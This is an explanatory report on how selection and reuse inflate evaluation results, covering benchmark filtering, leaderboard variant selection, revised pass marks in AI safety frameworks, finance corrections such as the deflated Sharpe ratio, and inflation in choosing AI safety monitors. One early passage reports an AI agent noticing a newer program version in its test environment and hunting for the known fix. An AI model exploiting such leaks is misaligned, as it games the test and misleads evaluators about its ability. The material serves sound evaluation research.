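Testers also have to decide how much history to remove. Epoch AI, a research organisation, deletes everything after the date of the bug report and blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. *SWE-Time* (2026) likewise lets agents inspect the history up to a cutoff for each case. Jain deletes the entire history, including older commits that a programmer could legitimately have consulted, so some of the drop in Jain's table may come from losing those older commits.

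Even when the history is clean, other parts of the test environment can contain clues. In one of Jain's cases, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the environment contained a newer version in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent inferred that the bug had been fixed and looked for the fix. Cleaning the history also doesn't remove what a model remembers from training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

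### Questions kept because models failed them

Benchmark builders often discard questions that current models can answer, to keep the benchmark from being too easy. This makes the models used for filtering look worse than they are, because some of their failures were bad luck or weaknesses that other models don't share.

Suppose model A takes a test of 1,000 questions, of which it always gets 300 right, always gets 300 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 400. It should score 50%. The builder keeps the 500 questions that A failed, which are the 300 it always gets wrong and 200 it missed by chance. On the answers used for filtering, A scores 0%. If it takes the 500 questions again, it should get half of the 200 right and score 20%.

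A later model, B, also scores 50% on the full test, but its strengths and weaknesses are unrelated to A's, so it scores 50% on the kept questions too. Anyone who sees only the filtered benchmark will think B is much better than A, although the two models are equally good. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme result on one measurement tend to be less extreme on the next. Real models share many weaknesses, so an equally good successor would usually score between 20% and 50% on the kept questions.

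Filtering with a panel of models reduces the problem, and Li (2026) explains in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* why some of it remains. Suppose a builder keeps a question if fewer than half of eight models solve it. When exactly three of the other seven models have solved a question, the eighth model's vote decides, and the builder keeps the question only if that model fails. A model's own vote therefore can't raise its score on the kept questions, provided the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

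Li measured the penalty by simulating panels from stored results. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a model scored 4.07 points lower when it was on a panel of eight than when an outside model took its place. With a panel of 96, the loss was 0.39 points. On the academic test MMLU, the loss fell from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64.

Li also had the panel vote on answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts and scored its members on their answers to another version. The penalty for a panel of eight fell from 4.05 points to 1.24. So most of the penalty came from the particular answers used in the vote, and roughly a third came from weaknesses that appeared in both versions.

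For a benchmark already in use, the effect was fairly small. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU whose builders removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li had stored results for five of the eight. On the MMLU questions that remained, these five scored 1.68 points lower than expected for systems of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower than expected, and Yi-6B scored 1.06 points higher. People also reviewed the questions after this filtering, so removing questions based on the models' answers may not explain the whole effect.

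The filtering did not reliably reverse the order of any two systems among the five and 70 unrelated ones. Li found 36 reversals after adding models descended from the filter models. In each, the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, whose model line had four of the eight votes. Filtering can therefore put a developer at a disadvantage because of the votes of related models.

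Filtering against a single model can leave a much larger gap. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions meant to be unanswerable from the options alone. The researchers filtered them until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. Part of that gap reflects GPT-5.6's greater ability, but Haiku's low score did not show that the options gave nothing away.

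Developers have been filtering test questions against existing models for several years. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones, and it reported results for the two groups separately. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that models related to GPT-3 did significantly better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones. The paper could not include a new set of filtered questions for comparison, as intended, because the version of GPT-3 used for the filtering was no longer available.

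Heavy filtering also makes a test's rankings less stable. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), filtering with stronger models lowered every model's score and changed the rankings. On two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the strongest filters left all models scoring between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank.

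Dan and colleagues used a similar method for a "Hard" subset of their benchmark. They started with tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and kept 51 of the 642. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.9% and 94.9% on the full benchmark, and 90.2% and 58.8% on the subset. The subset helps distinguish strong models, but the 31-point gap there corresponds to a 2-point gap on the full benchmark. A family whose failures helped select the tasks will also score lower on them than its general ability warrants.

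Builders can reduce these distortions by filtering with models they will not rank. If they have to rank the filter models too, they should report those models separately and publish results on the unfiltered questions.

### One test set, many rounds of development

Developers who keep whichever changes raise their test score are gradually fitting their system to the test, even if they never train on it. In principle this can go very far. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 400 sets of random answers. Each scores close to 50%. The person reverses every set that scored below 50%, then combines all 400 by majority vote. The expected score is about

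½ + √(k/n) / π,

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. Here that gives 60%, with no knowledge of the subject. On new questions the method would score 50%.

Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed a way to limit what each test reveals. A program stands between the analyst and the holdout, the data kept back for testing:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program scores it on both the training data and the holdout.
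2. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the training score, which the analyst could have calculated anyway.
3. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the program returns the holdout score with a little random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs a new holdout.

The program also adds noise to the tolerance, so that the analyst can't work out individual answers by submitting models close to the limit. An analyst whose models generalise well can ask many questions, because only signs of overfitting use up the budget. In one simulation, the labels were random, so no model could truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst who repeatedly used an ordinary holdout to choose variables appeared to reach over 60%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

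*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for competitions. The leaderboard stores a team's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by at least a fixed step, the leaderboard displays the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it keeps displaying the old one.

With a step of 5 points, the Ladder would stop the 400 random submissions. Their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so none would come close to 55%. The leaderboard would display 50% every time, and the person would never find out which sets to reverse. The drawback is that it would also hide a genuine improvement of 4 points. A second version of the Ladder therefore compares the old and new submissions question by question, and sets the step according to how much chance could have contributed to the difference. For k submissions, the error in the best displayed score is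 at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

which grows very slowly with k.

Both methods require an operator who keeps the test answers secret. They offer little protection for a benchmark like SWE-bench, because its tasks and solutions are public and developers can run it as often as they like. The reusable holdout also needs training data of the same kind as the test data, which a general language model usually doesn't have.

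Private testing lets a developer choose the best result even when the leaderboard's operator controls the test. Chatbot Arena rates models using votes from people who compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. On the usual rating scale, a 50-point lead over an otherwise equal model means winning about 57% of votes against it.

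The operators, then called LMArena, replied that the variants differ in quality, so a company that picks the most popular one is choosing a better product. They also argued that a published model keeps collecting new votes, which correct for early luck. New votes can do that if they come to outweigh the old ones, but they can't correct for a variant that suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users. The rating would accurately reflect those voters' preferences but would still be a poor guide to how useful the model is elsewhere.

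Two large studies found less overfitting from reuse than these examples suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, image collections that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models kept nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

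*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Kaggle scores competitors on one part of the test data during a contest and uses another part to decide the result. The two scores usually agreed closely, with little sign of substantial overfitting despite many submissions.

These findings are good evidence that ordinary development does far less damage than a deliberate attack, but weaker evidence about today's agent benchmarks, which are much smaller. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 0.2 points. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points. Li cites a study of its top 30 submissions in which exact statistical tests found no significant difference between any submission and the next. A team that picks its best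 agent by a 1-point lead on such a benchmark may be choosing mostly by chance.

The same risk applies to shortened benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues selected 80 of their 350 tasks so that 21 combinations of model and agent software would score about the same on the 80 tasks as on the full set. The averages were 66.07% and 66.10%, but the tasks had been selected to produce this match. The team therefore ran a better check by also testing the short version on six combinations that they had not used in the selection.

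### Pass marks that change after the results

Suppose the hypothetical company had promised in June to use its monitor only if it caught at least 90% of harmful transcripts at a 5% false-alarm rate. The monitor catches 87% in the test, and the company then decides that 85% is enough. The measurement is still correct, but passing no longer means meeting the standard the company set in June.

AI companies' safety frameworks contain pass marks of this kind, and the companies revise them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain capabilities. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect model weights against some insiders with access to the systems that process them. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put the ASL-3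 safeguards in place as a precaution. It had not established that the model's capabilities required them.

Anthropic narrowed the requirement eight days before it announced that it was applying the standard. The dates don't show whether it already knew that its security fell short of the older wording, or whether the approaching release prompted the change. Opus 4's safeguards met the narrower standard, but the announcement is no evidence about whether they met the wider one.

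There is a good argument for allowing such changes. People often write thresholds before anyone has tried to meet them, so a threshold may turn out to be impossible to meet, irrelevant to the real danger or wrong. Refusing to correct it would mean continuing to make decisions by a rule known to be bad.

Dan and colleagues corrected many such mistakes in SWE-bench Pro. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The agent could reasonably read the instructions as asking for the name "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample". No system solved the task in their first round of tests. After they stated the naming rule in the instructions, all five systems they tried solved it.

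The team found some of these faults by examining failed attempts, which mainly reveals mistakes that lower models' scores. Correcting only those mistakes would have raised scores. But a separate audit compared every task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without looking at results, and also checked for tasks that were too easy. The team discarded 33 tasks because their tests were too weak.

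They also limited how they could change the benchmark to fit the results. They never rewrote a hidden test to agree with an instruction. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, had to solve the new version from the text alone. They accepted the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

When a company rewords its safety framework, it rarely has a hidden test to check the new wording against. It can still publish both versions side by side, explain the change, state which results it had already seen, and report whether the model would have passed under each version. If the change is justified, the company loses little by disclosing that the model failed under the old wording.

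## How far should the best of many results be marked down?

A team that tries many variants and reports the best should mark that result down to allow for luck. The markdown depends on how many variants the team tried, how much their results vary by chance and how similar the variants are. Finance has the most developed methods for calculating it, because a computer can test millions of trading strategies on the same few decades of prices.

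### Why the best worthless strategy looks good

Most of these methods start from the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk:

Sharpe ratio = mean excess return / standard deviation of excess returns.

The excess return is the return above that of a safe asset, such as short-term government debt. A strategy that beats the safe asset by an average of 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1. Investors usually quote annual figures. Going from one day to 250 independent trading days multiplies the mean by 250 and the standard deviation by √250, so the annual ratio is 0.1 × √250, or 1.58.

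A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will be above or below zero by chance. With y years of returns, the measured annual ratio roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y. After one year, about one worthless strategy in six has a ratio above 1. A researcher who tests ten of them and keeps the best will probably have one that looks impressive.

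Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for how high the best ratio will be on average. If N independent trials all have a true ratio of zero and their measured ratios have variance V, then

expected best ratio ≈ √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value with a share p of the standard bell curve below it, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577.

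The formula comes from the way the bell curve thins out at its upper end. Take N draws from a standard bell curve and let α = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). Each draw has a 1/N chance of exceeding α, so on average one of them does. Now let β be the extra distance over which that chance falls by a factor of e, which makes α + β equal to Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)). If the chance keeps falling at the same rate, the average number of draws above α + xβ is e^(−x), and the chance that there are none is

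exp(−e^(−x)).

This is the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is γ. The best draw therefore averages α + γβ, which rearranges to the expression in square brackets. The approximation is good even for small N. For ten trials it gives 1.57, and the exact value is 1.54.

| Independent worthless trials | Expected best annual ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best annual ratio, 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
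| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 |

Most of the inflation in the expected best ratio comes from the first few dozen trials. Bailey and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the shortest record that keeps this ratio down to a chosen level. To keep it at 1, a researcher with two years of data can try about seven independent strategies, and one with five years can try 45. They describe this minimum length as necessary but not sufficient to avoid overfitting, since a researcher can overfit a longer record too.

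### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The expected best ratio is a natural hurdle for the winner of a search, but a worthless winner will clear it more than 40% of the time, because it is only an average. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, therefore measure how far the winner is above the hurdle relative to the uncertainty in its own ratio:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + ((k − 1)/4)·SR²) ).

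SR is the winner's measured ratio and SR₀ is the hurdle from the previous formula, both per period, not annual. T is the number of returns, s is their skewness and k is their kurtosis. Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.95.

Skewness measures asymmetry. A strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally loses a great deal has negative skewness. If the big loss doesn't occur during the test, the mean comes out too high and the standard deviation too low, and both errors inflate the Sharpe ratio. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a bell curve. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator, which brings the score closer to 0.5.

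Bailey and López de Prado's example is a strategy with an annual ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 daily returns, or five years. It was the best of 100 independent trials whose annual ratios had a variance of 0.5, and its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. With 250 trading days a year, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The daily ratio is 2.5/√250 = 0.158.
2. The variance per day is 0.5/250 = 0.002, and its square root is 0.0447.
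3. For 100 trials the bracket in the hurdle formula is 2.53, so the daily hurdle is 0.0447 × 2.53 = 0.113. That is 1.79 on an annual scale.
4. The numerator is (0.158 − 0.113) × √1,249 = 1.59.
5. The denominator is √(1 + 3 × 0.158 + 2.25 × 0.025) = 1.24.
6. The score is Φ(1.59/1.24) = Φ(1.28) = 0.90.

The strategy fails, but if it had been the only one tried, the hurdle would have been zero and the score above 0.9999.

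The deflated Sharpe ratio measures how surprising a result would be if the strategy's true ratio were no higher than the hurdle. The chance that the strategy works also depends on how common good strategies are. A blog post that codes the same example, *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), confuses the two when it gets 0.8997 with 252 trading days and concludes that the strategy has a 10% chance of earning nothing. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors in using the ratio.

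The variance of 0.5 is larger than the roughly 0.2 that theory predicts for worthless strategies with five years of data. Skewness and kurtosis don't explain the gap, because their terms are zero when the true ratio is zero. Either the 100 strategies differed in quality, or something else, such as dependence between one day's return and the next, made the measured ratios noisier than the theory predicts. If the strategies differed in quality, a hurdle based on 0.5 treats real differences as luck. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading strategies, uses the theoretical variance instead. In the example above, that would lower the annual hurdle from 1.79 to 1.14 and raise the score from 0.90 to 0.99, which is a pass.

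A pass mark of 0.95 is also much stricter than it sounds. Suppose all 100 strategies are worthless and independent, with bell-shaped returns. The hurdle is then 2.53 standard errors above zero, and the best strategy must be another 1.64 above that to score 0.95. The chance that any of the 100 does this is about 0.15%, rather than the 5% that the pass mark suggests. A test that passed a worthless winner 5% of the time would require 3.28 standard errors instead of 4.18.

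### How often the winner falls below the median

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the selection directly by picking the best strategy on half of the record and ranking it against the others on the other half. They repeat this for many ways of dividing the record. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the other half.

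Suppose a researcher tries four strategies and splits the record into four equal blocks of time. The table gives each strategy's profit in each block.

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| R | −1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four. For each choice, the researcher adds up the profits in the chosen blocks, picks the winner and ranks it on the other two blocks.

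| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Its place on the other blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | P (10) | 4th |
| A and C | Q (8) | 1st |
| A and D | P (11) | 4th |
| B and C | Q (9) | 2nd |
| B and D | Q (8) | 1st |
| C and D | Q (7) | 2nd |

The winner lands in the bottom half twice, so the estimate is 2/6, or 33%. Both failures come from P's one very good block. Q, which has the highest profit over the full record, never falls below the median, so the 33% applies to this way of choosing strategies and isn't the chance that Q is bad.

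In practice Bailey and colleagues suggest 16 blocks, which can be halved in 12,870 ways (the paper prints 12,780), and they would rank by Sharpe ratio or any other measure. They convert each rank to a logarithm of odds. With N strategies and r counted upwards from the worst, it is

λ = ln( ω / (1 − ω) ), where ω = r/(N + 1).

A negative λ means the strategy that won on one half of the data ranked below the median on the other half. One suggested rule is to reject a strategy if the estimated probability of a negative λ exceeds 5%. If every strategy is worthless, this probability averages 50%, since winning on one half doesn't predict performance on the other.

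In one example, the estimate was 74%. The winners all had positive Sharpe ratios on the half of the data used to choose them, mostly between 1 and 3, but about 78% had negative ratios on the other half. For a real investment strategy, the estimate was only 4% (one passage gives 0.04%), and about 3% of the ratios on the other half were negative.

The procedure makes no assumption about how the trials are related, because it uses all their returns side by side. But its result depends on which trials the researcher includes. Adding fifty bad variants lowers the median, which makes a mediocre winner look safe. Conversely, Harvey and Liu (2013) point out in *Backtesting* that a method based on ranks can penalize a profitable strategy merely because the alternatives are better.

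Suppose, as an extreme case, that four strategies make exactly the same profit over the full record. Whichever made the most on one half must have made the least on the other, so the estimate is 100% even if all four are excellent. In their earlier paper, Bailey and colleagues had proved the same for the Sharpe ratios of strategies with equal averages and equal volatility. A high estimate therefore means that choosing among the candidates added nothing, but it is weak evidence about whether they make money.

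### Four corrections for many tests

General corrections for multiple testing are much older than the deflated Sharpe ratio, and they work with p-values. A strategy's p-value is the chance that a worthless strategy would do at least as well in a single test, and the usual cutoff for significance is 5%.

Harvey and Liu use six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Without any correction, the first five pass.

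The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests. Each p-value must be at most 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and only the first strategy passes. Holm's method starts with the same limit for the smallest p-value but raises it after each pass. The second p-value, 0.009, is below its limit of 0.05/5, or 0.01. The third, 0.0128, is just above its limit of 0.05/4, or 0.0125, so the method stops and two strategies pass.

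Benjamini and Hochberg's method starts from the largest p-value. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/6, and accepts that strategy and every one with a smaller p-value. The sixth and fifth p-values are above their limits, but the fourth, 0.0135, is below its limit of 0.033, so four strategies pass. Benjamini and Yekutieli later made the method valid for any kind of dependence among the tests by dividing the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is 2.45 for six tests. The fourth limit becomes 0.0136, and the same four strategies barely pass.

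| Method | What it keeps to 5% | Dependence between trials | Strategies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of even one false discovery | Any | 1 |
| Holm | Chance of even one false discovery | Any | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of discoveries that are false | Independent or positively related | 4 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Expected share of discoveries that are false | Any | 4 |

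Holm's method never accepts fewer strategies than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity. Both remain valid when trials are related, but they can be much too strict. If 100 trials are near copies of one strategy, Bonferroni's method still requires a p-value of 0.0005, although the researcher has in effect run one test.

Harvey and Liu show the average return a new strategy needs under each correction, assuming 300 tests, 20 years of monthly returns and 10% annual volatility. The strategy needs 0.37% a month to pass a single test without correction, 0.62% with Benjamini–Yekutieli, 0.69% with Holm and 0.70% with Bonferroni. Real strategies that earn between 0.37% and 0.62% a month will mostly fail all three corrections.

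Researchers disagree about which error to control. Harvey and Liu recommend Benjamini–Yekutieli, arguing that an asset manager can tolerate a small share of bad strategies, unlike a space mission, which can't tolerate even one failed part. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, reply that investors are offered only the best strategy, not the whole list of discoveries, so they all lose money if that strategy is false.

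The answer should depend on how many of the results someone will use. A fund that runs 40 accepted strategies can tolerate two bad ones, which is the average number if the expected share of false discoveries is 5%. Someone who will use only one strategy cannot spread the risk this way. However, the two kinds of method differ only when some of the strategies are real. If every strategy is worthless, which is the case López de Prado and Lewis worry about most, any discovery is false, so keeping the expected share of false discoveries to 5% also keeps the chance of making any to 5%.

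### White's Reality Check

The economist Halbert White published a different kind of test in 2000, called the Reality Check. It asks whether the best of many strategies beats a benchmark, such as holding the market, by more than luck would explain. It works out what luck would produce from the returns themselves:

1. For every strategy, the researcher calculates its return minus the benchmark's in each period, and notes the largest average difference.
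2. A computer builds an artificial history by drawing short runs of consecutive periods at random from the real one. It uses the same periods for every strategy.
3. It subtracts each strategy's real average difference from its artificial one, so that no strategy has a true advantage, and notes the largest result.
4. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best result is at least as large as the real one.

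If 120 of 1,000 artificial histories produce a better winner than the real one, the p-value is 0.12 and the real winner fails the test. The test limits the chance of announcing a winner when no strategy beats the benchmark. It requires no assumption about how the strategies are related, because strategies that are nearly identical remain so in every artificial history. But it does assume that returns behave similarly throughout the record.

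Bailey and colleagues group the test with methods that adjust the p-values of regression coefficients, and consider such methods valuable mainly for strategies built on an econometric model. That seems too narrow, because the test uses only returns, and White and two co-authors had already applied it to simple technical trading rules.

A more practical difficulty is that the test needs the full returns of every trial, including those the researcher discarded. It also loses power when the list includes many poor and volatile strategies. Step 3 treats each of them as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, so their large swings in the artificial histories raise the threshold that the best strategy must beat, even if none of them had a realistic chance of being the best.

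A p-value also doesn't measure how good the winning strategy is. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) describes a way to compute a confidence interval for the winner's true Sharpe ratio that accounts for its having been chosen for its high measured ratio. The method assumes that the measured ratios of all the strategies jointly follow a normal distribution.

### Harvey and Liu's markdown

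Investors have long used a simpler rule, which is to cut any backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu replace the fixed 50% with a calculation. They convert the ratio into a p-value, correct that p-value for the number of tests, and then convert it back into the Sharpe ratio that would have produced the corrected p-value in a single test. If the N tests are independent, the correction is

corrected p-value = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

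For example, an annual ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008. Correcting for 200 tests raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.32, a cut of almost 60%.

They applied this to three well-known strategies for American shares. The first buys shares with high earnings relative to their price and bets against those with low earnings. The second buys shares that have recently done well and bets against those that have done badly. The third exploits the tendency of low-risk shares to do better than theory predicts.

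| Strategy | Annual Sharpe ratio | Cut after 10 tests | Cut after 50 tests | Cut after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-to-price | 0.43 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Momentum | 0.67 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Betting against beta | 0.78 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Harvey and Liu conclude that halving the Sharpe ratio is too lenient for ratios below 0.4 and too harsh for those above 1, where their cut is at most 25%. This makes sense because a weak result is much easier to produce by luck. The length of the record also matters. Momentum and betting against beta have fairly similar ratios, yet the cut for momentum is more than twice as large. Judging by the test statistics, betting against beta has about 87 years of data and momentum about 49, which accounts for much of the difference.

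The correction used in the middle step determines which kind of error this method controls. The simple version above assumes independent tests. For a new strategy, Harvey and Liu use Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini–Yekutieli with a model of earlier discoveries that allows for correlation between them.

The marked-down ratio measures the strength of the evidence and is not a forecast. Suppose a researcher tries 100 worthless strategies on one year of data, and the best has a ratio of 2.53, the expected maximum. The method cuts this to about 0.4, although the true ratio is zero. The evidence is only as strong as a ratio of 0.4 would be in a single one-year test.

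### When nobody knows the number of trials

The Reality Check and the probability of backtest overfitting need the returns from every trial, and the other methods need the number of trials. Bailey and colleagues complain that researchers almost never report that number. Even an honest researcher may not know it, because other people's failed attempts on the same data count too. Harvey and Liu cite a survey which found that researchers had tested at least 316 factors to explain share returns, and they think thousands more may have gone unpublished.

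One reply is that the hurdle rises slowly, so a rough count will do. This is only partly true. Going from 100 trials to 1,000 raises the hurdle by 29%, but in Bailey and López de Prado's example that is enough to change the verdict from doubtful to hopeless:

| Independent trials | Annual hurdle | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| 46 | 1.59 | 0.951 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.900 |
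| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.640 |

A researcher who is unsure how many independent trials were run can instead report the largest number at which the strategy still passes. Here that number is 46, with the variance held at 0.5, and readers can judge whether the true number is plausibly that low.

The number of trials is also hard to define, because trials overlap. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched through thousands of monthly trading rules that varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell and the direction of the bet. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and under an ordinary test, the chance that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1%. Over about four years, 1.27 is 2.5 standard errors above zero, roughly what the best of 100 independent trials would reach by chance. The thousands of rules were therefore equivalent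 to about 100 independent ones, though a single random series gives only a crude estimate.

López de Prado and Lewis estimate the number of independent trials by sorting them into groups. They turn the correlation ρ between each pair of strategies into a distance,

distance = √(½(1 − ρ)),

which is 0 for strategies that move together perfectly, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. They then compare strategies by their distances to all the others. An algorithm tries different numbers of groups and keeps the grouping in which strategies are close to members of their own group and far from the nearest other one. The number of groups stands in for N. They prefer this to assuming the same correlation between all trials, as an earlier method by Harvey and Liu did, because variants of one idea resemble each other much more than they resemble variants of another.

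Grouping helps with overlapping trials, but it can't recover trials that nobody recorded. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* avoids that problem by keeping a log. The log held 545 trials when the researchers evaluated their planned strategies on 139 days of returns, which gave a hurdle of 0.26 for the daily Sharpe ratio, or about 4 on an annual scale. None of the strategies came near it. The hurdle is probably too high, because the researchers counted every logged trial as independent, including many that measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. After a further exploratory study, the log held 1,620 trials, which would raise the hurdle only to about 0.29 by the same formula.

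### Real strategies that fail

A threshold strict enough to reject lucky strategies will also reject some good ones. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, tested on five years of daily data with normally distributed returns, has a 96% chance of passing a single test at the 5% level. If it is one of 100 independent trials, that chance falls to 53% under a correction that limits the chance of any false discovery to 5%, and to about 21% if the strategy must reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95.

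López de Prado and Lewis accept this drawback because a false discovery loses investors' money, while a missed one only loses them an opportunity. Fund managers share in the gains but not the losses, so they already have good reason to avoid missing a good strategy, and the statistical test should protect the investor. This argument is reasonable for someone deciding whether to buy a strategy. It is weaker for a researcher deciding which ideas to study further, because a false lead wastes some time but a missed one may never come up again.

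A researcher can also recover some of the lost power without relaxing the standard. Using ten years of data instead of five raises the same strategy's chance of reaching 0.95 from 21% to 71%. With still only five years of data, cutting the number of trials from 100 to 10 raises that chance to about 55%, but the researcher has to decide beforehand which ten are worth trying.

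## Do corrections built for trading work for AI evaluation?

The basic idea behind the trading corrections works for AI evaluation, but much of the deflated Sharpe ratio does not. Picking the best of many noisy results overstates performance, whether the results are returns or detection rates. In both cases, the size of the overstatement depends on the noise and the number of trials. But AI testers have to measure the noise differently, and they need another method for rare failures.

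### Twenty equally good probes

Suppose the hypothetical company trains twenty probes, each of which truly detects 70% of harmful cases. It tests them on 200 harmful cases and reports the highest measured rate. Each probe's measured rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. If the twenty errors are independent, the highest measured rate averages 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the company will report about 76%.

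The errors are unlikely to be independent, because all twenty probes face the same cases. Suppose that of 200 cases, 120 are so obvious that every probe catches them, 40 are so well hidden that every probe misses them, and each probe has an independent 50% chance of catching each of the remaining 40. Each probe still detects 70% on average, but luck now affects only 40 cases. The standard deviation is √(40 × 0.25), or 3.2 cases, which is 1.6 percentage points. The best probe will score about 73%.

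If every pair of probes has errors with correlation ρ, then

expected inflation ≈ 1.87 × standard error × √(1 − ρ).

The shared part of the error moves all twenty scores together, so it doesn't help one probe beat another. In practice the company doesn't know ρ, or whether the probes are equally good. It can estimate the inflation by repeating the whole selection on resampled cases:

1. It draws 200 cases at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all twenty probes' results on each case together.
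2. It picks the probe that does best on these cases.
3. It subtracts that probe's score on the original cases from its score on the resampled ones.
4. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the differences.

This estimate is too low when several probes are nearly tied. Equally good probes get different scores in the original data by chance, and resampling carries those gaps over as if they were real. Smaller resamples are noisier, which makes the chance gaps matter less, so *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) draws only m = N^0.9 of the N cases and multiplies the average difference by √(m/N).

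For equally good probes with bell-shaped errors, the method recovers on average 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true inflation, where m is the number of cases drawn in each resample and N is the total number of cases. With 200 cases, drawing all of them recovers 71%, drawing 117, as the N^0.9 rule requires, recovers 79%, and drawing 20 would recover 95%. But with very small resamples, the method treats real differences between probes as ties, so it can lower a good winner's score too much.

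Xu and colleagues applied the correction to 14 AI benchmarks, and it lowered the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest cut was on a test with only 50 tasks. In the SWE-bench Verified results as of February 2026, it lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025 were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

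### How AI test results differ from returns

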